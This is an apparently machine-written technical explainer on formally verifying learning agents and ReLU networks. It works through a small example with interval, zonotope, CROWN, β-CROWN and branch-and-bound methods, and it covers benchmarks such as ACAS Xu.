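# Verifying learning agents: neural-network verification and partial programs

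## What it means to verify a learning agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot or a self-driving car. A learning agent gets part of its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm, not an engineer, adjusts the agent in response to data or experience. Verifying such an agent means showing that it meets a requirement, or specification, which states precisely what the agent must or must not do, in a form a program can check. Formal verification, the strictest method, uses mathematics or exhaustive computation to cover every case the requirement mentions, whereas testing covers only a sample.

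Engineers already verify some ordinary software. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, cite seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification and so obtained a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The subject here is whether anyone can do something comparable for an agent that learns. Answering that requires some definitions first.

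### Agents, policies and networks

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) defines it by four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected reward over time, usually counting later rewards for less.

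A small example will serve throughout. A cart rolls towards a wall. Its state is a pair of whole numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v. Each second the agent picks a change of speed a from {−1, 0, +1}, and the state one second later is

v' = max(0, v + a)

d' = d − v'

The "max" keeps the cart from rolling backwards. For instance, if d = 10 and v = 3, choosing a = −1 gives v' = 2 and d' = 8. This world is deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The requirement is that d ≥ 0 at all times, which means the cart never goes through the wall.

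Training pushes up the average reward, while a requirement has to hold in every case. If the reward each second is the cart's speed, training favours fast driving, and a policy can collect a lot of reward before crashing into the wall.

For the cart, a policy could be a table with one action per state. When the state is a camera image, such a table is impossible, and the policy is usually a neural network. A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most verification methods assume networks of this kind, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). Training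 adjusts the weights and biases. A network for the cart might take in d and v and output a score for each of the three values of a, and the agent would then choose the value with the highest score.

### Requirements, verifiers and counterexamples

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes a requirement on a network by itself as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ is a condition on the input and Ψ is a condition on the output. Verifying a network N means determining whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies Φ(x). Typically, Φ requires every coordinate of x to be within a small number ε of its value in some reference input, and Ψ might require the network to give the same label as it gives the reference input. Researchers have studied this property, robustness to small disturbances, more than any other.

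The same question can be stated as a search for a counterexample, an input that satisfies Φ and violates Ψ. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states the search as a logical query for an x in the permitted region that satisfies every layer's equation but violates the safety condition. The network is safe on that region exactly when the query has no solution. Some papers, including *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), use the output condition to describe the *unsafe* outputs, so "yes, verified" means that no permitted input produces an output that meets the condition. For an agent that acts over time, a counterexample is a whole run. If the cart is at d = 2 with v = 2 and its policy picks +1, then d = −1 a second later, and this run shows that the policy is unsafe.

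A verifier is a program that tries to settle such questions. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Any violation that random testing finds is real, but even a million trials without one do not prove that the property holds for untested inputs.

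Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it cannot. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a verifier as returning a number. If the number is positive, every output in the over-approximation satisfies the requirement, so the network's real outputs do too. If it is not positive, the result is inconclusive, because the output that violates the requirement may be a *spurious* counterexample, one that the network never produces.

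### The form of a verification theorem

A requirement on a network's inputs and outputs covers one decision at a time. For the cart, an example is "whenever d ≤ 5 and v ≥ 3, the network picks −1". The requirement "d ≥ 0 at all times" covers a whole run, in which each decision changes the state in which the agent makes the next one. Proving it means accounting for how the world responds as well as what the agent chooses.

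Russell and colleagues give the general form of a theorem about an agent's design: "If environment satisfies assumptions ϕ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." For the cart, ψ is d ≥ 0 at every second. The assumption φ contains the two update equations and some condition on where the cart starts and how fast it is going. Less visibly, it also contains the claims that the agent reads d and v correctly and that its choice takes effect within the second. On a wet floor the equations may be false. The theorem would remain true there, but it would not cover that cart. (ψ can fail its author too, when it permits behaviour that nobody wanted.)

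The conditional form also lets engineers divide the work. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a research workshop held in 2024, describes "assumption/guarantee" as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow, largely regardless of verification technique. In one project it covers, researchers split a planetary rover into four components and verified each with the technique that suited it. They then combined the results by using the guarantees of one component as assumptions for the next.

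### Why a learning agent is harder than ordinary software

A proof about ordinary software also needs assumptions, but they concern a computer, which people designed. For Russell and colleagues, perhaps the most salient difference is that the correctness of traditional software refers to a fixed and known machine model, while a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. They mention that one can avoid modelling the real environment by proving only that the agent acts correctly given the knowledge it has. This weakens the result, since an agent with a mistaken belief about where the wall is could act correctly by that standard and still hit it.

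The other difficulty is that nobody wrote the agent's behaviour. Someone verifying a hand-written program can usually follow its author's reasoning, because the code divides into named parts, each with a purpose. A trained network consists of weights that an algorithm set to reduce an error or raise a reward. If the network has in some sense learned to brake in good time, no line of code specifies that behaviour for a reviewer to check.

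These two difficulties tend to occur together. Designers turn to learning partly because they do not know enough about the environment to program the right behaviour in advance, so learning is most attractive where φ is hardest to state.

Statistical learning theory offers weaker guarantees, called "probably approximately correct" bounds, under which the learned rule's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Russell and colleagues judged in 2015 that these bounds mostly applied to somewhat unrealistic settings, such as learning from labelled examples drawn independently from a single fixed source, or a lone agent with a simple architecture that can observe the full state of its world. Even in those settings, meaningful bounds required prohibitively large samples. Verifying a learning agent also involves the ordinary task of proving that the code implements the intended learning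 algorithm.

### The question as the 2015 agenda put it

The agenda by Russell and colleagues grew out of a 2015 conference and became the basis of an open letter that drew nearly 7,000 signatures. It briefly mentions work on verifying neural networks and on partial programs, agent programs that leave some decisions to be learned but let the designer impose structural constraints on behaviour. Much remained to be done before anyone could say with high confidence that such an agent "will learn to satisfy its design criteria" under realistic conditions.

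For neural networks, the agenda cites three works: a 2006 volume edited by Brian Taylor on verifying and validating networks, a 2010 book by Johann Schumann and Yan Liu on networks in high-assurance systems, and Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 conference paper, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. For partial programs, it cites Andre and Russell's *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2002) and Diana Spears's 2006 chapter, "Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents". A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, contains the same passage and cites the same five works.

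Five citations is a small number, and the field was young. Pulina and Tacchella believed that theirs was the first formal verification of a machine-learning technique of this kind. decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a blog post about their paper, quotes a 2003 literature review that concluded that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification".

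The longer survey, unlike the published agenda, questions whether formal verification is the best route to high confidence in large, complex AI systems. Software-engineering methods and standards might be better. Or formal verification might be best in the long run but cost too much for the teams closest to building a superintelligence when they need it. In that case, the survey suggests, it would be more useful to find out which kinds of bug are most dangerous and which tools prevent them.

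The 2026 workshop report describes promising work on verifying systems that learn their behaviour, but still finds "many open research problems". These include scale and the difficulty of stating requirements. The report's examples of requirements range from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to being polite and letting people pass when that is culturally appropriate.

### Three objects of proof

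Verifying that an agent, in the agenda's words, "will learn to satisfy" its criteria means showing that its future training will turn out well. This is a stronger claim than that a finished network passes a check. The works the agenda cites prove results about different objects, and much confusion comes from treating a result about one as a result about another.

**A trained policy.** After training, the weights are fixed, and the proof concerns that one network. Pulina and Tacchella trained a network with three hidden neurons on 141 simulated examples to predict the position of an industrial robot arm's end along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. All the examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, the range they regarded as safe, so they wanted to prove that no prediction could fall outside it. The network's estimated error was only 0.024 metres on average, but this average did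 not rule out large errors, and their verifier found joint angles for which the prediction left the safe range. It also found violations at limits of 0.45 and 0.55 metres. The tightest limit it could prove was 0.575 metres, about 64% wider than they wanted.

In a **program with open choices**, a person writes part of the program and learning fills in the rest. The proof concerns the written part and must hold whatever is learned, so nobody needs to inspect the learned part. In Andre and Russell's 2002 paper, learned behaviour must conform to the partial program it is given. This constrains the structure of the behaviour but is not a safety theorem. According to the results in their 2000 paper, learning converges to the best policy the program allows, and that policy is only as safe as the program and the reward make it.

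**The learning process.** The most ambitious kind of proof covers whatever the agent may become as it keeps learning. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) is an early attempt by Diana Gordon, who later wrote the 2006 chapter under the name Spears. Her agents follow plans written as finite-state automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows, each arrow labelled with the actions that trigger the move. Before deployment, a program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach to confirm that the plan has the required properties. In operation, the agent edits its plan to suit new circumstances and rechecks it after each edit. If a check fails, the counterexample guides the choice of a different edit or a repair.

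Gordon proved that certain kinds of edits never break certain useful classes of properties, so an agent that makes only those edits doesn't need to be rechecked for those properties. For other edits, she devised algorithms that recheck only what the edit could have affected. In her experiments, one of them ran up to half a billion times faster than checking from scratch. Her plans also don't specify which of the permitted actions the agent takes in a given state, which is presumably why the agenda lists her chapter under partial programs, though the harder part of her work concerns learning.

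Pulina and Tacchella point out that her results do not carry over to neural networks, because her plans have a finite number of states and their network computes with continuous quantities. They also ran into the problem she was trying to solve. In some cases, after they added a single example to the training data and retrained the network, their verifier could no longer confirm a limit it had proved for the earlier version.

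## How a property of a trained network is proved

Open-loop verification checks a requirement on a network's inputs and outputs for one pass through the network, leaving out what the resulting action does to the world. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the task using the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The verifier must decide whether X contains a counterexample, which is an input x with f(x) in Y. Usually X is a box, in which each input number ranges between two limits, and linear inequalities define Y.

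A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods work:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the requirement be y ≤ 0.6, so Y contains every y above 0.6. Let z₁ = x and z₂ = x − 0.5 be the inputs to the two ReLUs, and let h₁ and h₂ be their outputs, so y = h₁ − h₂.

This network is small enough to check by hand. For x ≤ 0, both ReLUs give zero, so y = 0. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first gives a positive number, so y = x. Above 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The largest possible y is 0.5, so the requirement holds. A verifier has to prove this with a method that still works with thousands of inputs, too many to graph.

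### Why every ReLU doubles the cases

A ReLU with input z is active when z is zero or more, and outputs h = z. It is inactive when z is negative, and outputs h = 0. Both functions are linear, so if the state of every ReLU is known, the whole network is linear. Finding its largest output is then a linear program, the maximisation of a linear expression under linear inequalities. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states. The four ReLUs in the example have 16 combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

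They also argued that no general shortcut is likely, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the extended version of *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange confirmed the NP-completeness claim but found gaps in both halves of the original proof. One half has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they did not show that a counterexample would be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU, which leaves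 a linear program. A standard result about linear programs then limits the counterexample's length.

The other half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as everything else in NP. The proof builds a network that imitates a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, small pieces of network compute the logic:

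not(x) = 1 − x

or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

A last neuron adds up the clauses, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true. Anyone who could quickly decide whether that output is reachable could quickly solve the puzzle. But a network's inputs can be fractions, so the construction needs another piece to exclude everything except 0 and 1. The piece in the 2017 proof failed to do this. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

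ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

They went on to show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one zero and one positive). But with a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

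All this concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. A counterexample is always short and easy to check, but a proof that none exists may have to cover a huge number of cases. If the complexity classes NP and coNP differ, as is widely conjectured, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

### Exact encodings

The most direct approach is to write the network as constraints for a general-purpose solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical combination of statements can be true. Pulina and Tacchella used this approach in 2010. They replaced their network's smooth activation function with an over-approximation, and refined the approximation whenever the solver returned a spurious counterexample. According to Katz and colleagues, the dedicated tools before theirs could handle only very small networks, such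 as a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

A ReLU needs no approximation, because an either-or statement captures it exactly:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

A solver that works through these alternatives one by one may have to check all 2ⁿ combinations. Reluplex postpones the choice between alternatives by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs the values that break a constraint. Reluplex treats z and h as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU constraint, and repairs them in the same way. In the experiments, it split a ReLU into its two states only after five repairs had failed to settle it.

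Reluplex also derives new limits on the variables as it runs, and these can settle a ReLU without any split. The same reasoning is enough for the example. Suppose there is a counterexample, so y > 0.6. Since h₂ is never negative:

h₁ = y + h₂ > 0.6, so the first ReLU is active and x = h₁ > 0.6

z₂ = x − 0.5 > 0.1, so the second ReLU is active and h₂ = x − 0.5

y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5

This contradicts y > 0.6, so no counterexample exists. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs.

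Reluplex was compared with five other solvers on eight simple queries about these networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two general SMT solvers answered none, two others answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. It returns either a counterexample or the verdict that none exists, and in exact arithmetic it is sound and complete. The tested program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, with checks on the accumulated rounding error, so it lacks that guarantee.

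Optimisers such as Gurobi need a different encoding, called a mixed-integer program: a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a variable a that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is not. If z is known to lie between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

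h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A ReLU is *stable* if l and u have the same sign, because it can then be in only one state and doesn't need the variable a. Otherwise it is *unstable*.

In the example, z₁ lies between −1 and 1 and z₂ between −1.5 and 0.5, so both ReLUs are unstable. The constraints are

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ a₁, h₁ ≤ x + (1 − a₁)

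h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, h₂ ≤ 0.5a₂, h₂ ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − a₂)

and the four settings of a₁ and a₂ give:

- a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0: h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0, so y = 0.
- a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0: h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, with 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, so y = x ≤ 0.5.
- a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1: h₁ = x and h₂ = x − 0.5, so y = 0.5.
- a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1: x would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5, which is impossible.

The maximum is 0.5. This method returns the true maximum and the input that produces it. It is sound and complete as far as the solver's arithmetic can be trusted.

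The solver's speed depends heavily on the limits l and u. Tjeng and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier. With limits computed for the small region around each image, a check took 3.5 seconds on average and the solver explored about two cases. With limits computed for all possible images, it took 58 seconds and about 650 cases. Their verifier was roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that alters its label, largely because tight limits left few ReLUs unstable. Even an exact method therefore needs a quick way to compute limits on the values inside a network.

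### Intervals and zonotopes

The simplest way is to push intervals through the network, one layer at a time. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the rules:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

−[a, b] = [−b, −a]

ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

For the example:

h₁ = ReLU([−1, 1]) = [0, 1]

h₂ = ReLU([−1.5, 0.5]) = [0, 0.5]

y = [0, 1] − [0, 0.5] = [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1]

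The upper bound is 1, but the requirement allows at most 0.6, so the result is inconclusive. If the whole interval were above 0.6, every input would be a counterexample.

Interval propagation is sound, and it takes only about twice as much computation as running the network. It is incomplete because it does not track how quantities are related. As Lemesle and colleagues point out, if x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], though the answer is always zero. In the example, y = 1 would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 at once, but h₁ = 1 only when x = 1, and then h₂ = 0.5.

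Zonotopes keep some of these relations. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of "noise symbols" ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each ranging from −1 to 1. Two quantities that contain the same symbol vary together, so x − x is exactly zero. Adding quantities or multiplying them by constants introduces no error. For an unstable ReLU, the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line is λz, the upper is λz − λl, and a new noise symbol covers the gap.

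In the example, x = ε₁. The first ReLU has l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and the gap is 0.5. The second has l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so λ = 0.25 and the gap is 0.375. Half of each gap goes into the centre and half into the new symbol:

h₁ = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂

h₂ = 0.25(ε₁ − 0.5) + 0.1875 + 0.1875ε₃ = 0.25ε₁ + 0.0625 + 0.1875ε₃

y = h₁ − h₂ = 0.25ε₁ + 0.1875 + 0.25ε₂ − 0.1875ε₃

The largest value is 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.875. This improves on 1 because part of the ε₁ in h₁ cancels against the ε₁ in h₂, but it is still not enough.

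A zonotope analysis over-approximates the outputs, and it is sound but incomplete. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that each unstable ReLU adds a symbol, so the analysis needs more computation as it proceeds. The parallel lines also admit impossible values. Here they allow h₁ to be as low as −0.5, though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses *constrained* zonotopes, which add two constraints per unstable ReLU to cut off the impossible corners.

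Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and symbols, but it also allows linear constraints on the symbols. A linear program finds the bounds. A star-set verifier can also split the set in two at every unstable ReLU, which makes it exact and therefore complete, but the number of sets can then grow exponentially.

### Linear relaxation

The tightest convex shape around one ReLU's graph, for z between l and u, is a triangle. It follows from the mixed-integer constraints if a may be any number between 0 and 1. The constraint h ≤ u·a means that a is at least h/u. Since l is negative, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a) is loosest when a is as small as possible, so put a = h/u:

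h ≤ z − l + l·h/u

h·(u − l)/u ≤ z − l

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this line encloses the triangle. No whole-number variables remain, so the problem is now an ordinary linear program. In the example, the top line for the first ReLU is h₁ ≤ 0.5(x + 1) = 0.5x + 0.5. To make y = h₁ − h₂ as large as possible, the program puts h₁ on that line and makes h₂ as small as the triangle permits, which is 0 or x − 0.5, whichever is larger:

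for x ≤ 0.5: y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 ≤ 0.75

for x ≥ 0.5: y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − (x − 0.5) = 1 − 0.5x ≤ 0.75

The bound is 0.75. But linear programs are slow for large networks and hard to run in parallel, and a verifier may need to solve a great many of them.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that needs less computation. It bounds each unstable ReLU with one line above and one below, then works backwards from the output, replacing each h with one of its two lines. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line gives the bound h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

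To bound y from above in the example, h₁ has a plus sign and needs its upper line, while h₂ has a minus sign and needs its lower line:

h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

h₂ ≥ α(x − 0.5)

y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α

Over x from −1 to 1, the largest value of the right-hand side is |0.5 − α| + 0.5 + 0.5α. With α = 0 this is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, no better than intervals. With α = 1 it is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is worse. With α = 0.5 it is

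0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75

and no other slope does better. (The zonotope in effect used α = 0.25, because its two lines had to be parallel, and 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.125 is the 0.875 found above.)

In a deeper network, the substitution continues layer by layer until only the inputs are left. The limits l and u for each hidden neuron come from the same procedure, with that neuron treated as the output.

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made the slopes adjustable. This variant, known as α-CROWN, starts from initial slopes and improves them by gradient steps, much as training improves weights, and it runs on the same graphics processors (GPUs). Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early makes the bound looser but never wrong. With the best slopes and the same limits on the hidden neurons, the bound equals that of the linear program, as it does here. It can be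 tighter than the linear program's bound because α-CROWN can tighten the hidden limits at the same time, while the linear program takes them as given.

CROWN and α-CROWN return a bound on the output and the linear function of the inputs that produced it. Both methods and the linear program on the triangles are sound but incomplete. In the example, all three give a bound of 0.75, while the exact bound is 0.5. At x = 0.5, the triangle for the first ReLU allows h₁ to be 0.75, although its actual value is 0.5.

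*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) gives a tighter relaxation of a single neuron by considering its individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. That would not help here, since each neuron has just one input. Relaxing both neurons together would help, because h₁ − h₂ never exceeds 0.5, but the number of possible groups of neurons grows quickly with the size of the network. The more common remedy is to split the problem.

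### Branch and bound

Branch and bound first applies a fast bounding method to the whole problem. If the bound is tight enough to prove the property, the verifier is finished. If not, it splits the problem into two cases and bounds each, and it keeps splitting the unsettled cases until it has proved all of them or found a counterexample. It can split on the range of an input or on the state of a ReLU. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but for images, which have thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split ReLUs.

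In the example, split on the first ReLU, which means splitting on the sign of x.

**If x < 0,** the first ReLU is inactive, so h₁ = 0. Also z₂ = x − 0.5 < −0.5, so the second is inactive too and h₂ = 0:

y = 0 − 0 = 0

**If x ≥ 0,** the first ReLU is active, so h₁ = x exactly. The second is still unstable, with z₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, and its lower line is h₂ ≥ α(x − 0.5). The best slope is now 1:

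y ≤ x − 1·(x − 0.5) = 0.5

Both bounds are below 0.6, so the requirement holds. One split was enough to prove it, without splitting the second ReLU. The second case needed a new slope, because keeping α = 0.5 there gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.25, which reaches 0.75 at x = 1, too high to prove the requirement.

Branch and bound is sound whenever the bounding method is. It might also seem to be automatically complete, since after enough splits every ReLU is linear and no approximation is left. Xu and colleagues showed that this is false if plain bound propagation does the bounding. Take the impossible case in which the first ReLU is inactive and the second is active. Then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x − 0.5, so

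y = 0 − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 − x

Plain propagation computes the maximum over the whole range of x, which is 1.5, at x = −1. It cannot use the two conditions that define the case, x < 0 and x ≥ 0.5, so it does not detect that the case is empty. With nothing left to split, the verifier can make no further progress. Xu and colleagues avoided this by using a linear-program solver to check such cases, but only when necessary.

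Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for that solver. Their method, β-CROWN, gives each split condition a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds the product to the bound. In the case above, −x and x − 0.5 are both supposed to be zero or more, so adding positive multiples of them can only raise the right-hand side, and the bound stays valid:

y ≤ 0.5 − x + β₁(−x) + β₂(x − 0.5)

Choosing β₂ = 1 + β₁ cancels every x:

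y ≤ 0.5 − 0.5(1 + β₁) = −0.5β₁

With β₁ = 0 the bound is already 0, which settles the case. As β₁ grows, the bound falls without limit, which can happen only if no input satisfies the conditions. Gradient steps adjust β along with α, and again any permitted values give a valid bound. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete. If the search runs out of time, it still returns a valid bound, taken from the worst of the cases explored so far.

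On one network that classifies small colour images, an older verifier that solved a linear program for every case averaged 2,368 seconds per property and explored about 1,000 cases. It reached the one-hour time limit on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%, although it explored about 208,000 cases. It was faster because bound propagation can handle many cases at once on a GPU. The older verifier's figures came from its own developers, so the hardware may have differed.

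The choice of which ReLU to split also matters. A common rule estimates how much splitting each ReLU would improve the bound and picks the one with the largest estimate. When Wang and colleagues switched to a newer rule, which tries out the most promising splits before choosing one, the average number of cases fell from about 510,000 to the 208,000 above, and the time fell by almost half.

### Getting more from each split

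A split can also tighten the limits on other neurons, but verifiers often don't use this. Suppose the verifier in the example had split on the second ReLU, at x = 0.5.

**If x ≥ 0.5,** h₂ = x − 0.5, and β = 0.5 gives the best bound:

y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − (x − 0.5) + 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.75

**If x < 0.5,** h₂ = 0, and again the best multiplier is 0.5:

y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 + 0.5(0.5 − x) = 0.75

The split has achieved nothing because the line 0.5x + 0.5 is still based on the first ReLU's original limits, −1 and 1, which are now out of date in both cases.

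β-CROWN can in principle update such limits after every split, but a large network has far more hidden neurons than outputs, and implementations have generally computed the limits once and kept them. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give an example in which recomputing them would take 10 seconds for each case. Their method takes 0.3 seconds. It turns each split condition into a linear inequality on the inputs and uses that inequality to shrink the input box, a step they call *relaxed clipping*. If the inequality is a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c ≤ 0 and aᵢ is positive, the new upper limit for input i is

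xᵢ ≤ (−c − the smallest possible sum of the other terms) / aᵢ

unless the old limit is already lower. If aᵢ is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit. The method then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons over the smaller box.

For the example, clipping gives a box from 0.5 to 1 in one case and from −1 to 0.5 in the other. In the first, x is always positive, so the first ReLU is stable and h₁ = x:

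y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5

In the other, l = −1 and u = 0.5, so the top of the triangle is lower than before:

y = h₁ ≤ 0.5(x + 1)/1.5 = (x + 1)/3 ≤ 1.5/3 = 0.5

Both cases are now settled, by a split that had been useless a moment earlier.

Clipping can also use a bound that is too loose to prove the property on its own. In the original problem, α = 0 gave the bound y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, whose maximum of 1 is too high. But this bound is at most 0.6 wherever x ≤ 0.2, so that part of the range is proved and can be discarded. On the remaining range, from 0.2 to 1, the first ReLU is active, and α = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the proof without a split. The slope α = 0.5 gave the best overall bound, but it would not have allowed any clipping, because its bound is 0.75 everywhere.

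When a condition cuts across a box at an angle, the box can fit the permitted inputs only roughly. For this, Zhou and colleagues offer *complete clipping*, which keeps the inequality and uses multipliers, as β-CROWN does, to tighten the limits of selected neurons directly. It is stronger than relaxed clipping but takes more computation. On one set of benchmark problems, it cut the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5 million. On another, nn4sys, it needed fewer cases than relaxed clipping (2.1 million against 2.7 million) but took more than twice as long.

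Both versions are still exponential in the worst case. The complete version had to check 1.1 billion cases, which took about 22 hours, to prove a stability property of a network that controls a simulated quadrotor. Without clipping, the same verifier had not finished after three days.

Current verifiers combine these methods. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' descriptions of their tools. α,β-CROWN, which includes Clip-and-Verify, combines bound propagation with branch and bound, adds constraints that link several neurons, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. NeuralSAT combines similar bounds with a technique from SMT solvers, recording each combination of ReLU states it finds to be impossible so that it doesn't explore that combination again. PyRAT and CORA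 use zonotopes. NNV, which uses star sets, first runs the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a coarse over-approximation, then a finer one, and uses exact analysis only if both are inconclusive.

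## What network verifiers can handle and how far to trust them

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which is too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, and its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores each piece of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest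 score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks when they tested Reluplex in 2017. One forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another forbids a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Each property covers a single piece of advice, not a whole encounter.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how today's verifiers handle the same properties. The competition checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three verifiers solved all 186, and one of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for most. Reluplex had run out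 of time on the strong-turn property, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to it in 0.37 seconds.

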